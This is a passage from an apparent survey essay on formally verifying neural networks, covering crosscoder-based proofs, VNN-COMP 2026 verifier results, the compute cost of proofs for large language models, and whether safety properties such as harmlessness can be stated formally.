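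Later work has extended the method to other small tasks. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) lists two follow-up papers. According to *Interactions between crosscoder features* (2026), one of them found that a more detailed explanation of how a network computes group operations (a generalisation of addition) gives a tighter bound for a proof of the same length. In all of this work, someone had to write a new proof by hand for each model and task.

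*Interactions between crosscoder features* tries to automate that step. A crosscoder is a learned dictionary that approximately reconstructs a model's activations at many layers from a single list of features. The proof carries the reconstruction error from layer to layer, as the rounding bound for a whole transformer does with rounding error. Part of the new error at each layer comes from features that interact inside a neuron.

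The test model writes simple stories and has 33 million parameters, about 4,000 times as many as Gross and colleagues' transformers (derived). The errors grow too large for the full proof to guarantee anything, and the bound is informative only within a single feed-forward layer. Training the crosscoder differently reduces the interactions. The strongest feature's average share of a neuron's input rises from 30% to 60%, and the rebuilt activations are almost as accurate as before (measured).

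*BlockCert* (2025) proves the last step in Lean, combining errors across the blocks of a transformer. If no block amplifies differences, the total error is at most the sum of the blocks' errors. But for real transformers that condition is an assumption, and each block's error comes from recorded runs. The kernel has therefore checked only the easy part of the argument, not the limit on amplification, which the other methods also fail to prove.

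### The largest networks that verifiers handle

Automatic verifiers combine bounds like those in the section on layers with a search that splits hard cases into smaller ones, without trying to explain the network. The annual competition VNN-COMP is the best record of what they can verify. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) reports 8 teams and 25 benchmarks. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) lists 13 tools and 30 benchmarks with 3,618 problems.

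| Network | Parameters | Inputs that vary | Result in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| VGGNet16, image classifier | 138 million | up to 150,528 | 18 of 18 proved |
| Image generator with a checking network | up to 68 million | 5 | 20 of 21 settled |
| Two-level lattice networks | up to 67 million | 2 | 32 of 32 settled |
| CIFAR-100 image classifiers | 2.5 to 3.8 million | 3,072 | 160 of 200 settled |
| Vision transformers | 68,000 to 76,000 | 3,072 | 123 of 200 proved |
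| Sentence classifier | 4,000 | 30 | 1,080 of 1,080 settled |

All of these figures are measured, and the results come from the overall winner, α,β-CROWN. "Settled" means proved or refuted with a counterexample.

VGGNet16 has about a seventh of the parameters of the billion-parameter transformer. But it reuses its weights across the image, so one pass takes about 15.5 billion multiply-adds, about the same as running 15 tokens through that transformer (derived). Verifiers have therefore already handled networks of this size, measured by arithmetic. However, VGGNet16 has no attention, and some of its 18 verification problems vary only one pixel.

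The transformers are much smaller. The largest has about 1/13,000 as many parameters as the billion-parameter model and 1/37,000,000 as many as Kimi K3 (derived). They have two or three layers, and their designers replaced the usual normalisation with a simpler kind to make verification easier. Both benchmarks are also several years old (VGGNet16 dates from 2022 and the vision transformers from 2023).

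Another tool, ACT, has credit for proving all 200 vision transformer problems, but I would rely on the winner's 123 instead. 

The benchmark leaves out images on which a strong attack succeeded, so a false proof would probably go unnoticed. ACT gave ten wrong answers on other benchmarks (measured), and NeuralSAT, which came fourth, gave 94. The organisers hope to require checkable proofs eventually, but for now the results depend on unverified programs, most of which run in floating point on graphics processors.

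*Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* comes closest to a large language model. It tests whether the next token stays the same within a small box for GPT-2, which has 124 million parameters and a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens. The results are sensitive to the safety factor the paper applies to sampled estimates. With a factor of 1.5, some certificates were false. Raising the factor to 2 eliminated the false certificates but reduced the measured share certified at radius 0.002 from 54% to 40%.

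Most properties in the competition are about robustness, meaning that a label must not change when the input changes slightly. Others cover whole ranges of operating conditions. A collision-avoidance network must give suitable advice for every aircraft position in a region, a controller must keep a drone stable, and a database index must keep its error within a set limit. A new version of the specification language also allows properties that compare two runs of a network, for example that a larger input never produces a smaller output.

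### The price of K passes

Suppose a proof of a useful property needs K times the arithmetic of one 1,000-token pass. Checking it then takes K times as much compute as checking the pass. For interval bounds, K = 2. The cubic proof above needs the arithmetic of about 840 passes by the direct count, so K = 1,000 represents a proof that exploits the model's structure. K = 1,000,000 would allow a search that splits a box into half a million smaller ones and computes interval bounds for each.

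| K | 1 billion parameters, kernel, unpacked | 1 billion parameters, kernel, packed | Kimi K3, kernel, packed | Kimi K3, verified program with vector instructions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | $340 | $1.70 | $170 | $0.03 |
| 1,000 | $170,000 | $870 | $85,000 | $17 |
| 1,000,000 | $170 million | $870,000 | $85 million | $17,000 |

All prices are derived from the central kernel rate and a price of 6 cents per core-hour. The packed columns assume the proof has the same mix of operations as a forward pass. For the smaller model, a packed proof with K = 1,000 takes 1.7 years on one core, or about 4 days on Google's 144-core machine (derived).

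Computing is therefore not the main obstacle up to K = 1,000, or up to a million with a verified program. The harder part is finding a proof that short. To cover all ten-token prompts with the arithmetic of a million passes, a proof has to account for 10⁴⁴ prompts per pass, about 200 billion times as many inputs as in the cubic proof for 20 numbers (derived). Boxes around token vectors don't help much, because a box small enough for today's bounds to work contains no other text.

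Claims about a single prompt are easier to prove. A model assigns a probability to every possible reply, and a few replies often have most of the total. If the replies checked so far obey a rule and have a combined probability of 0.97, the model breaks the rule with probability at most 0.03, even if every unchecked reply breaks it. *BEAVER* (2025) counts the forward passes needed to bound a model's output distribution, and proves that no other method can reach a given precision with fewer. A kernel could in principle check those passes, if it also bounds the probabilities.

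### Can anyone state the right property?

A kernel can only check a proof of a precise statement, such as "the label stays the same." "The model never gives harmful advice" is too vague to prove, and people disagree about whether formal statements can capture what matters about a language model at all.

Sceptics can argue that harm isn't a property of text. The same dose of a drug may be right for one patient and dangerous for another, and the reply alone doesn't show which case applies. A list of forbidden phrases misses paraphrases, and a classifier that detects harm makes mistakes, so a theorem about either isn't a theorem about harm. Simple rules also tend to be false for a model that follows instructions, since a user can ask it to repeat the forbidden sentence. Adding exceptions for harmless cases requires the judgement that the formal rule was supposed to replace.

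*Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026), a survey of 38 studies, finds that translations of ordinary language into formal specifications usually have the right syntax but often the wrong meaning. A proof of a mistranslated requirement gives false assurance. The survey also describes a study in which blocking most of an agent's unsafe actions did not reliably lead to safely completed tasks, so even good rules for single steps may not ensure the property people want. *CheckINN* (Desmartin, Komendantskaya and colleagues, 2022) similarly argues that robustness covers only a small part of safety for image classifiers.

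Many useful properties of a model can be stated without mentioning harm. For example, its output should be valid code in a given format, a compressed model should choose the same tokens as the original, and an assistant shouldn't reveal a particular password. *Bounded PCTL Model Checking of Large Language Model Outputs* (2025) lets users write properties of text in a temporal logic, which can express what must happen at some point or never happen as the model generates a reply. Average performance on a fixed set of questions can also be defined formally, and Gross and colleagues' theorem template accepts any scoring function.

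A theorem can use a classifier to define "harmful", as long as it names the classifier. *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* (2026) aims for formal bounds on the probability of a harmful output. If a classifier defines "harmful" in such a bound, a smaller question remains about whether the classifier is any good, and people can test that separately.

One task of the competition's sentence classifier is to recognise when a user asks whether they are talking to a machine, because European law requires a chatbot to say so. In each problem, a question and its paraphrases are converted to vectors, and the property to prove is that the classifier recognises every point in the smallest box around them. This is a precise version of the legal requirement, but the box contains points that match no sentence, other paraphrases may lie outside it, and the theorem doesn't cover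 the large model that produced the vectors. The property was also false in 662 of the 1,080 problems (measured).

The sceptics are probably right about broad terms such as "harmful", but proofs about whole models are currently out of reach even when the claim can be stated formally. One such claim is that no ten-token prompt makes a model's most likely reply a certain 20-token access key. This claim is useful, and very likely true if the model never saw the key, since the prompt is too short to contain it. But none of the methods described so far could prove it for the billion-parameter transformer.
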